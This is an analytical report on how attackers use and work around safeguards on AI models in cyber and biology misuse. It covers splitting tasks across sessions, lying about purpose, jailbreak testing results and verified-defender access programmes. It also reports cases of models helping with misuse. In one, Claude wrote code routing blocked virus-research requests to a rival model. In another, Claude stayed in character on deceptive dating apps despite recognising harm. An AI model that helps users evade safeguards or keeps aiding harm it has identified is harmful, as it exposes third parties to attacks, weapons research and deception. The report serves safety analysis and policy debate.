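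Google's description of everyday misuse also supports this view, since attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. The Android malware PromptSpy sends a description of the victim's screen to a small Gemini model and asks where to tap. The request includes a harmless persona and looks like a geometry problem, so a safeguard that examines only that request would find very little sign of misuse.

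Google also writes in the May report that attackers haven't achieved "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". The sentence comes from a passage about attacks on AI systems, in which criminals tamper with the software around a model, such as the code libraries that connect it to other programs. It most naturally means that attackers are breaking into that software because they can't compromise the model itself. It isn't a finding that models reliably refuse harmful requests, and an appendix to the same report lists expert personas as a way in which attackers steered models past their guardrails.

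Google's later findings suggest that attackers are using AI more heavily. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), an account of the company's September report, describes a Chinese group using Gemini throughout its attacks, from gathering intelligence to developing tools. A criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens by describing attackers' growing use of systems in which several AI agents work together.

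Some of this activity took place on models that Google couldn't monitor. In May, Google reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had probably used AI to develop a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool if the attacker already had a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't think the model was Gemini and doesn't say which one it was. The criminals could have used a rival's production model or an unrestricted one, so the case supports neither view.

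OpenAI has also had people return to misuse its models. After OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about them, Anthropic found a Kenyan political operation that had Claude write fake grassroots tweets in batches of exactly 50.

### What the models refused

These guarded models refused some requests, but they also helped with an influence operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and for Telegram channels. The material supported the government and Russia and attacked France. The operator also had Claude draft staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and devise a scheme for scoring employees' articles.

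The operator then asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to stories that relied on anonymous sources, and the operation continued. Earlier, Claude had pointed out that the scoring scheme rewarded political loyalty, and the operator had kept the criteria but described them in neutral terms.

The refusal was probably worthwhile, because a false public accusation of this kind could get somebody arrested or killed. But it removed only one item from a programme of propaganda and surveillance that Claude otherwise helped to run.

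Anthropic reports the same pattern in other cases:

| Who was asking | What Claude or its filters refused | How the user carried on |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller sessions, in which Claude refused less consistently |
| A user linked to Chinese local security services | A weekly report for suppressing unrest | Asked again and got guidance naming ten private citizens to target |
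| A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including one involving a document that Claude had identified as political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Got help with many of the software tools for surveillance |
| A weapons group in northern Yemen | Many requests about missile guidance | Hid the purpose, split up the work and got enough help to continue |

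In most of these cases, Claude refused when the harm was visible in the request and helped when it wasn't. The clearest example is the Iranian malware developer, whose openly malicious requests Claude nearly always refused. But Claude supplied many of the parts of a phishing kit when the developer asked for a web page, a login box and a script in separate sessions.

Attackers don't always need to hide the harm from a guarded model. A Chinese company used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character.

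The Yemeni group's results help show how much "enough help" can achieve. The group used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing flight-control code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Claude's refusals may have slowed it down, but so would the difficulty of building a missile, and we can't separate the two effects in this case.

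### Biology, where the filters held better

The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report, by contrast, involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. It was worried because their research could also help someone make a weapon.

In May 2026 a filter on Claude blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus so that it spread more easily and escaped the immune system. The requests came through a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to American models. After the blocks, the platform's developer sent such requests to a competitor's model and added a test that failed if one reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, under the impression that it was fixing needless refusals. The research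 continued, and Claude later helped edit write-ups that described the changes to the virus more as losses of function than as gains.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models reliably block such work, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two much weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

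The filters blocked much less in the remaining cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to make the virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help make it stronger. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely without interruption. Anthropic says this was by design, since the filter is meant to keep novices from getting known weapons with catastrophic potential.

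The biology filters were strong on a narrow range of topics and permissive outside it. Users whose work they blocked had to accept a weaker model or go to another company. Hardly any of the people in Anthropic's cyber cases seem to have faced that choice, because Opus and Sonnet would do most of what they wanted.

### Whether a guarded model that helps this much is still guarded

This complicates citing the reports as evidence that attackers lack helpful-only models. GTG-20006 had AI help with scouting, phishing, intrusion, theft and staying hidden. A model that helps at every stage of an attack is nearly helpful-only for that user and that job, because its refusal to answer a question about nerve gas would make no practical difference to the attacker.

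On compliance alone, this view is correct. GTG-1002 had to tell one lie and divide up its work, and GTG-20006 may not have had to do even that. A model's refusal rate on a developer's test set is a poor guide to how often it will refuse such users, because the test set contains openly harmful requests and these users didn't need to make many of those.

Refusals did stop some requests, which is the usual reply, but the table above shows that this often achieved little. Most of the users reworded the request, broke it up or settled for something slightly milder. The reports may still understate the effect of refusals, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable, and so they feature people who persisted and had some success. Someone who asked for ransomware and gave up after three refusals would probably not appear in them.

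Working around refusals also takes effort, since a user with a true helpful-only model doesn't have to invent a cover story or disguise the purpose of each task. This extra effort is easy to exaggerate. Programmers with nothing to hide also divide long jobs among several agents because it is a sensible way to organise them, so GTG-1002 would probably have built much of its system even if Claude had never refused anything.

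The difference is clearer on lasting access, since Anthropic could see what these groups were doing and ban them. Many also used accounts opened under false identities, or access they had stolen or bought. But bans came late and didn't always last. The developer of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and a man producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

Banned users also keep what the model has already made for them. One consultant used Claude to build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the account stopped the design work but left the system in place. The Yemeni group had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Attackers who need a model throughout a long campaign depend on access to it much more than those who need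 it only to build something.

The other reply is that newer safeguards are stronger, and there is some reason to believe this. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have filters that block requests for activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft as they come in. Detecting GTG-1002, by contrast, took time. The September report also found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos.

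That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 came out partway through the period, and the American government blocked its distribution for part of that time. Mythos was open only to organisations Anthropic had vetted, so a lack of misuse there is better evidence about the vetting than about refusals. Attackers may also have seen no need to switch from Opus while it worked for them. And Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

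Better evidence comes from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, which Anthropic calls by its domestic name, Zhipu. Before releasing a later model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of leading American models by having them solve capture-the-flag problems. It started with Fable but eventually gave up because the cyber safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Z.ai isn't a criminal gang, and it needed answers in bulk, while a hacker might need only a few. Still, the safeguards led a skilled and determined user to stop trying to get offensive ability from Fable.

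However, they drove it only as far as the next model. Fable's own filters do something similar when they pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8, since many of these attackers were already using Opus models. The stronger safeguards therefore mainly limit the capability available to attackers. They keep the newest skills out of reach but leave the previous generation's available, and in 2026 the previous generation was good enough to help break into government systems. How much protection this gives depends on how far ahead the best model is, and on whether other developers guard theirs as closely.

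Even a better filter can't identify who is asking. Anthropic concludes from the biology cases that a filter can't reliably determine an expert user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for users it trusts.

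## The view that vetted defenders now hold the least restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that check who a computer security defender is and what work they do, then lift some of the restrictions that other users face. These programmes are the basis for the view that the advantage has moved to defenders. If most attackers are lying to an ordinary production model, while an approved penetration tester (someone a company pays to try to break into its systems) has a stronger model that rarely refuses, the tester has the less restricted tool.

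People in the security industry often make the more modest claim that defenders have caught up with attackers. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode, quoted by SecurityBrief, says that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI" and that verified access lets ArmorCode's teams reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would. The argument that some defenders are ahead depends mostly on what the programmes now allow.

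### How verified access works

A hosted model can't verify who is using it, so the developer vets users beforehand. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page revised in October 2026, sets out the procedure. An individual applicant shows government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Organisations must confirm that they protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication, and those that want to do offensive testing must also run background checks on staff.

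Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, and independent bug hunting within the programme's rules. A firm that tests other companies' networks needs a second approval for each service it sells. Its customers may receive finished reports that its staff have reviewed, but may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

Developers keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and people review some of what its automated systems flag. OpenAI also monitors approved users, limits what they may use the models for and has them sign legal attestations. Since September 2026, it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes phishing difficult. This makes sense because stealing an approved account could be easier than passing the checks.

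For approved users, the developer can loosen the filters around a model or train the model itself to refuse less. OpenAI's programme shows how different the results can be.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI released its first model specifically for security work, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, describes three levels of access: the public GPT-5.5, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a small number of organisations.

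OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the public version either flagged the chat or offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site has the flaw. A verified defender got the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, the model refused the verified defender too. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do it and tested the program on a local server.

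OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more willing to help with hacking, not to be much better at it. An updated version in June reproduced known flaws somewhat more often on one benchmark (85.6% against 81.8%), but only about 30 partner organisations could use it, according to the news site CyberMaterial.

Meanwhile, the public models were becoming more restrictive. OpenAI estimates that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on its earlier models, and accepts that they inconvenience harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates on the leading models.

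OpenAI responded by expanding its programme, by then called Daybreak, and dividing it in two. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters, for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives GPT-5.6-Cyber to people who develop exploits or test defences by attacking them. OpenAI trained this version of Sol further to improve its hacking skills and reduce its refusals.

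### What the completion rates measure

To show the difference, OpenAI built a test from requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. It then measured how often each model did what the request asked. The results appear in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Requests completed |
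|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The 2.0% figure is surprising because Daybreak Blue removes the filters, yet users get almost nothing more from the model on this test. A request has to get past both the filters and the model's own training, and Sol refuses about 98% of these requests even without the filters. Removing them could therefore free only the few requests that Sol would already answer. The small gain doesn't mean that the filters are weak, since they might well block most of the same requests if the model refused fewer of them.

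One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Sol refused both with the filters on and with them off, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how to do it. OpenAI had to retrain the model to get from 2% to 95%.

The example also suggests that OpenAI loosened its limits during the summer. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, among other things, for verified defenders. Stolen cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts without a password, so a tool for decrypting them is very close to a tool for credential theft. A tester might need one to find out what an intruder could steal, and OpenAI now seems willing to supply it to people whose work it has checked.

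These figures are weak evidence about everyday defence, because OpenAI chose requests that would show what Daybreak Red adds. Most defenders spend their time on other work, such as reviewing code, reading logs and installing patches. The 98% refusal rate won't apply to Blue users doing that work. But OpenAI gives no completion rate for ordinary defensive requests, which readers would need to judge how much of the "safety penalty" that Talos complained about remains for Blue users.

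A model can complete a request and still answer it poorly. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. The Next Web, a technology news site, concludes that the extra training helped with one kind of offensive work but not with everything else a security researcher does.

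Sol even did best on ExploitBench, a harder test in which a model must turn a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit. This was the Daybreak Blue version, which completed 2.0% of the requests in the table. Sol apparently will write a serious exploit for a benchmark while refusing nearly every request for offensive help elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the benchmark looks more like a controlled exercise, or the wording of the requests matters more than their content. The completion rate measures only how Sol responds to one collection of prompts, so it might greatly understate how much exploit work a Blue user could get from it.

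Some evidence suggests that the extra willingness is useful in practice. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could have combined to escape one of its protective barriers, and reported them to Google. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. SpecterOps was an early customer whose praise OpenAI chose to publish, so his account is a good illustration of what the model can do but weak evidence of what a typical user gets.

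### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. It is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI restricts access to it more tightly.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's main results. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The ExploitGym result is the better guide to the gain in skill because OpenAI had trained both Cyber models to refuse less, whereas some of the gap on Linux could come from Sol refusing.

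OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework for rating dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was one level lower, at High. The rating is less definite than it may sound. When OpenAI first considered giving a model this rating, in August, it wrote only that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

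Earlier models refused certain kinds of request. In response to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems that a researcher has authorised. In the test for this, the model has a hard assignment and is surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added written safety instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

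Keeping the model within an authorised scope protects bystanders if it goes too far. It would presumably do much less against a dishonest user, who could describe a victim's network as authorised. Vetting users well therefore matters more when a developer relies on scope instead of refusals.

OpenAI has so far given few users access to GPT‑6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes this to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. The first users were selected Daybreak Red customers, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend the model to the rest of Daybreak Red over the following weeks, and it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every customer in that tier. Even approved users of GPT‑6 Cyber face limits, as OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes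 misuse detection and blocks on high-risk activity.

### Anthropic's programme and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the first Mythos-class models to a few organisations in April 2026, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program offered vetted defenders the less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards.

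In October Anthropic joined the two together. The Cyber Verification Program now includes Mythos at every level and has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
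| Specialized Access | Attacking critical systems, such as power grids, with permission | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for that tier.

In the spring, an independent researcher had no way to use Mythos. By December, the same person could apply with a passport and a paid subscription and expect an answer in about two days.

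It is harder to say how willing the model is to help once the researcher has it. Anthropic describes the benefit as "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning looser filters, which is closer to Daybreak Blue than to Daybreak Red. Mythos 5.1 also keeps its refusal training, and Anthropic warns approved users on the help page that the model may still refuse, and the filters may still block, work that their tier allows. Anthropic gives no completion rate like OpenAI's, so it is unclear whether an approved tester gets more help from Mythos or from GPT-5.6-Cyber. Claude may have been refusing fewer professional requests than Sol to begin with.

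Google seems to be taking a similar approach. Riley notes that it put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

### How many defenders have access

Few enrolment figures are public. AlgeriaTech, a news site, repeats a report that OpenAI's programme had reached "thousands of verified defenders and hundreds of teams" before May 2026. Nearly all of them must have had the public model with looser filters, because GPT-5.5-Cyber only entered a limited preview that month and still had about 30 partners in June. Judging by the completion rates, looser filters alone wouldn't have got them much further with advanced offensive requests. Probably far fewer people have a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber than have some kind of verified access.

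Cost and paperwork keep some defenders from getting access. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies rely on cannot. When attackers get similar tools, these volunteers will face the attacks. O'Shei still welcomes the restriction as a way to buy time.

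The objection is right about the most permissive models but too strong about the rest. Both companies accept individuals, and Anthropic names open-source maintainers among the intended users of Defense Access. But an individual can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. A small testing firm with no accreditation or public record of finding flaws can't easily qualify either. It must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply evidence such as a recent client reference.

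Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which an organisation works and the chance that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel the organisation to share its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but they mean that an honest security team in the wrong country may be refused however good its paperwork is. Governments can also restrict who gets access. After the United States lifted the export controls that had cut off Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations", according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

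One of the developers' two replies is to subsidise access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months, and local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can register their interest. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security in August. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic had earlier provided $4 million in donations and other support through Glasswing. Subsidies help people who can't afford access, but only if they pass the checks.

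The other reply is that defenders can benefit without holding the model. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* explains that companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products, though their customers don't automatically get direct access to the models. Anthropic lets business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for flaws and suggest fixes. In a project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits look for flaws in open-source software on the maintainers' behalf. OpenAI reports 65 projects under review, 1,885 possible problems, 661 patches written and 458 accepted.

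This may well be the better way to protect a small company, which would probably not know how to use a model that writes exploits. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about refusals. A customer whose security product runs on GPT-5.6-Cyber can't ask that model what a suspicious file does, because the customer's own chatbot is still the public version.

### Delay and dependence

Many people will learn that they need verified access when a model refuses them, which is a bad time to start an application. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes an example from the spring, when its writer was using Claude to investigate a worm that searched for Claude Code files. Claude blocked one of the writer's questions and linked to the Cyber Verification Program's application form.

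Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for a corporate security review but slow next to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which was over in a few days. After approval, an administrator on most business accounts must still switch the access on for the right people, and customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for Mythos. Teams can avoid these delays by applying early, so the delays mostly hurt teams that didn't expect an attack, and those teams often have the least help of other kinds.

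A team that has access can also lose it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation using Anthropic's developer platform can also lose the programme's benefits by exceeding its limit of 75 or 25 users, in which case all its workspaces lose them until the number comes down. This is unlikely to affect incident responders, since Defense Access has no default limit, but a red team already at its limit could halt its own work by adding one more user.

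Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models, which Anthropic and OpenAI help to decide. A firm that annoys its supplier, or submits a weaker application than its rival, may end up with worse tools.

OpenAI answers that the restriction is meant to be temporary. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before similar offensive abilities become widely available. If that is right, giving the models to a few thousand people now is better than waiting until everyone can have them safely. But the argument works only if those people fix the software everyone else depends on before the window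 closes. Patch the Planet's figures are mixed. Maintainers had accepted about seven in ten of the patches, but the accepted patches amounted to only a quarter of the problems the project had identified, some of which may turn out not to be real.

### How far this is from a helpful-only model

Within computer security, GPT-5.6-Cyber complies almost as readily as a helpful-only model would. It completes 95% of a set of requests chosen for being risky, so few trained refusals remain to get in a tester's way. The resemblance ends outside that field, where a helpful-only model would also try to answer. Anthropic states that its programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved hacker who asks Mythos about a dangerous virus meets the same biology filters as before.

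At every tier, Anthropic forbids using its models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic), mass destruction of data, and physical damage. It also forbids any request that states a malicious purpose. These bans are aimed at users such as ransomware gangs, and few honest defenders will need what they forbid.

The developer also monitors approved defenders. Employees testing a helpful-only model inside OpenAI are monitored too, but criminals who want a model without refusals usually want to avoid monitoring. For defenders, the main problem with monitoring is confidentiality. Investigating a break-in can mean giving the model stolen passwords, customers' records and details of unfixed flaws, and a company may not be allowed to send these to an outside supplier, even if the supplier's model wouldn't refuse to process them.

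Approved defenders do very well on capability, since GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 are among the strongest models that anyone outside a laboratory can use. They do worst on lasting access, because the developer or a government can end it. An attacker with a production account can also lose access, but can open another account under a false name, which a defender who has shown a passport and signed the terms can't do.

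## How much of a helpful-only model a jailbreak recovers

People who think attackers already have unrestricted models often point to jailbreaks, while people who rely on threat-intelligence reports reply that attackers rarely bother with them. Both could be right, because a jailbreak may work very well and still be harder to find than a convincing lie to tell the model. Developers and governments pay experts to break the safeguards, and the results give a fairly good idea of how well jailbreaks work and how much effort they take.

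### How a jailbreak differs from a pretext

A jailbreak changes the form of a request so that the safeguards don't react to its content. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that make this possible. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request to make these two aims conflict. Refusal training also covers fewer kinds of text than the model's earlier training, so it may not cover a harmful request in an unusual format.

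An attacker who uses a pretext states the request openly but lies about who is making it. An attacker who splits a task into parts may not need to lie, since each part is harmless by itself.

The difference matters most when the developer tries to fix the problem. The developer can often train a filter to recognise the form of a particular jailbreak. A good pretext is harder to block because an honest user might type the same words. The harm in a split task is visible only to someone who sees all the parts. But testers and attackers mix the methods. Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak includes custom software and teams of models, so published jailbreak results also cover a good deal of task-splitting.

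Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), minor jailbreaks unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway, narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently gets accurate, harmful information out of a model over many exchanges.

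Only a universal jailbreak gives a user something like a helpful-only model. OpenAI worries less about other jailbreaks because a serious hacking job takes many exchanges with the model. It argues that if an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the model's work would get worse and the attacker's costs would grow exponentially.

### How long testers need to find a universal jailbreak

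The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but they took much longer to find on some models. For biological misuse, an expert needed about 40 times as long on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. Davies's talk gives the increase as ten minutes to seven hours, a factor of 42, so it probably refers to the same two models.

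The time also depended heavily on the subject. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, since benchmark scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. If that is right, jailbreaks worked more easily for hacking requests in 2025 mainly because developers had put more work into safeguards for biology, and this could change quickly once they did the same for hacking.

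In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including ones that took several steps.

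The system cards for later models give more detail:

| Safeguards tested | Who tested them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; some steps of longer tasks after about two more days |
| Similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Public competition, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
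| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, including for long tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The tests differed too much to show that Anthropic's safeguards are stronger than OpenAI's. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute could read the filter's reasoning. On Fable 5, the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went, and its work was unfinished when Anthropic released the model. It warned that the time it had spent on Fable 5 did not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

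The competition was also a weaker test than its 1,000 hours might suggest. According to Anthropic, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. A criminal with a paid account could presumably do both. Participants also had to finish whole hacking tasks, whereas the institute's first success on Fable 5 only got the model to answer questions.

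This difference partly explains how Anthropic could write at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic uses the term for a method that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, and the institute's method couldn't reliably finish the long ones. People who announce jailbreaks often use a looser standard. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

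Most attackers are less skilled than these testers and would start with public methods. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of the requests.

### What the filters changed, and what they cost

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 gives the clearest measure of what the filters add. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a test in which a model reproduces known flaws in open-source software.

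The jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks when the filters weren't allowed to block anything, and on 10.0% with the safeguards on. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards against this jailbreak, and its success rate with them on fell to 0%.

The last figure applies to one attack, and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks for the same model show that the automated search missed a lot. Skilled people who can see the filters' reasoning may be better at finding jailbreaks than a very expensive search. But the fall from 83% to 10% came before OpenAI had patched this jailbreak, so even the unpatched filters stopped most of what the jailbreak would otherwise have allowed.

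Anthropic measured the effect of its filters with an automated attacker built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker tried to make other Claude models complete short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns per attempt and could break a task into smaller pieces or go back and try something else when blocked. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their normal safeguards. It got Fable 5, which had much stricter filters, to complete 5%. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models of about Opus 4.7's ability could usually do, so Fable 5's low score is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill.

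OpenAI has since worked on the model's own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI adds that the improvement holds over longer tasks, both in its own tests and in outside testing. This should help because an attacker who gets past the filters now faces a model that refuses more often. But about one request in twelve on that set still gets past the trained refusals, and a determined user can make many attempts.

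Stricter filters block more legitimate work. Anthropic sets its filters to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a disguised harmful request has to look very safe to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and tools for hiding from security software, which the filters should always block.
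- High-risk work that professionals also do, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. The filters block this for the public because they can't check who has permission.
- Low-risk work, such as scanning public systems. The filters allow a lot of this but also block a large fraction as part of the margin.
- Benign work, which the filters should allow.

Log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart are in the benign group. So when Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face read the logs of its break-in, they were refusing work that Anthropic meant to allow.

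Fixing a jailbreak can make these mistakes more common. The June report that led the American government to restrict Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this method more than 99% of the time, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

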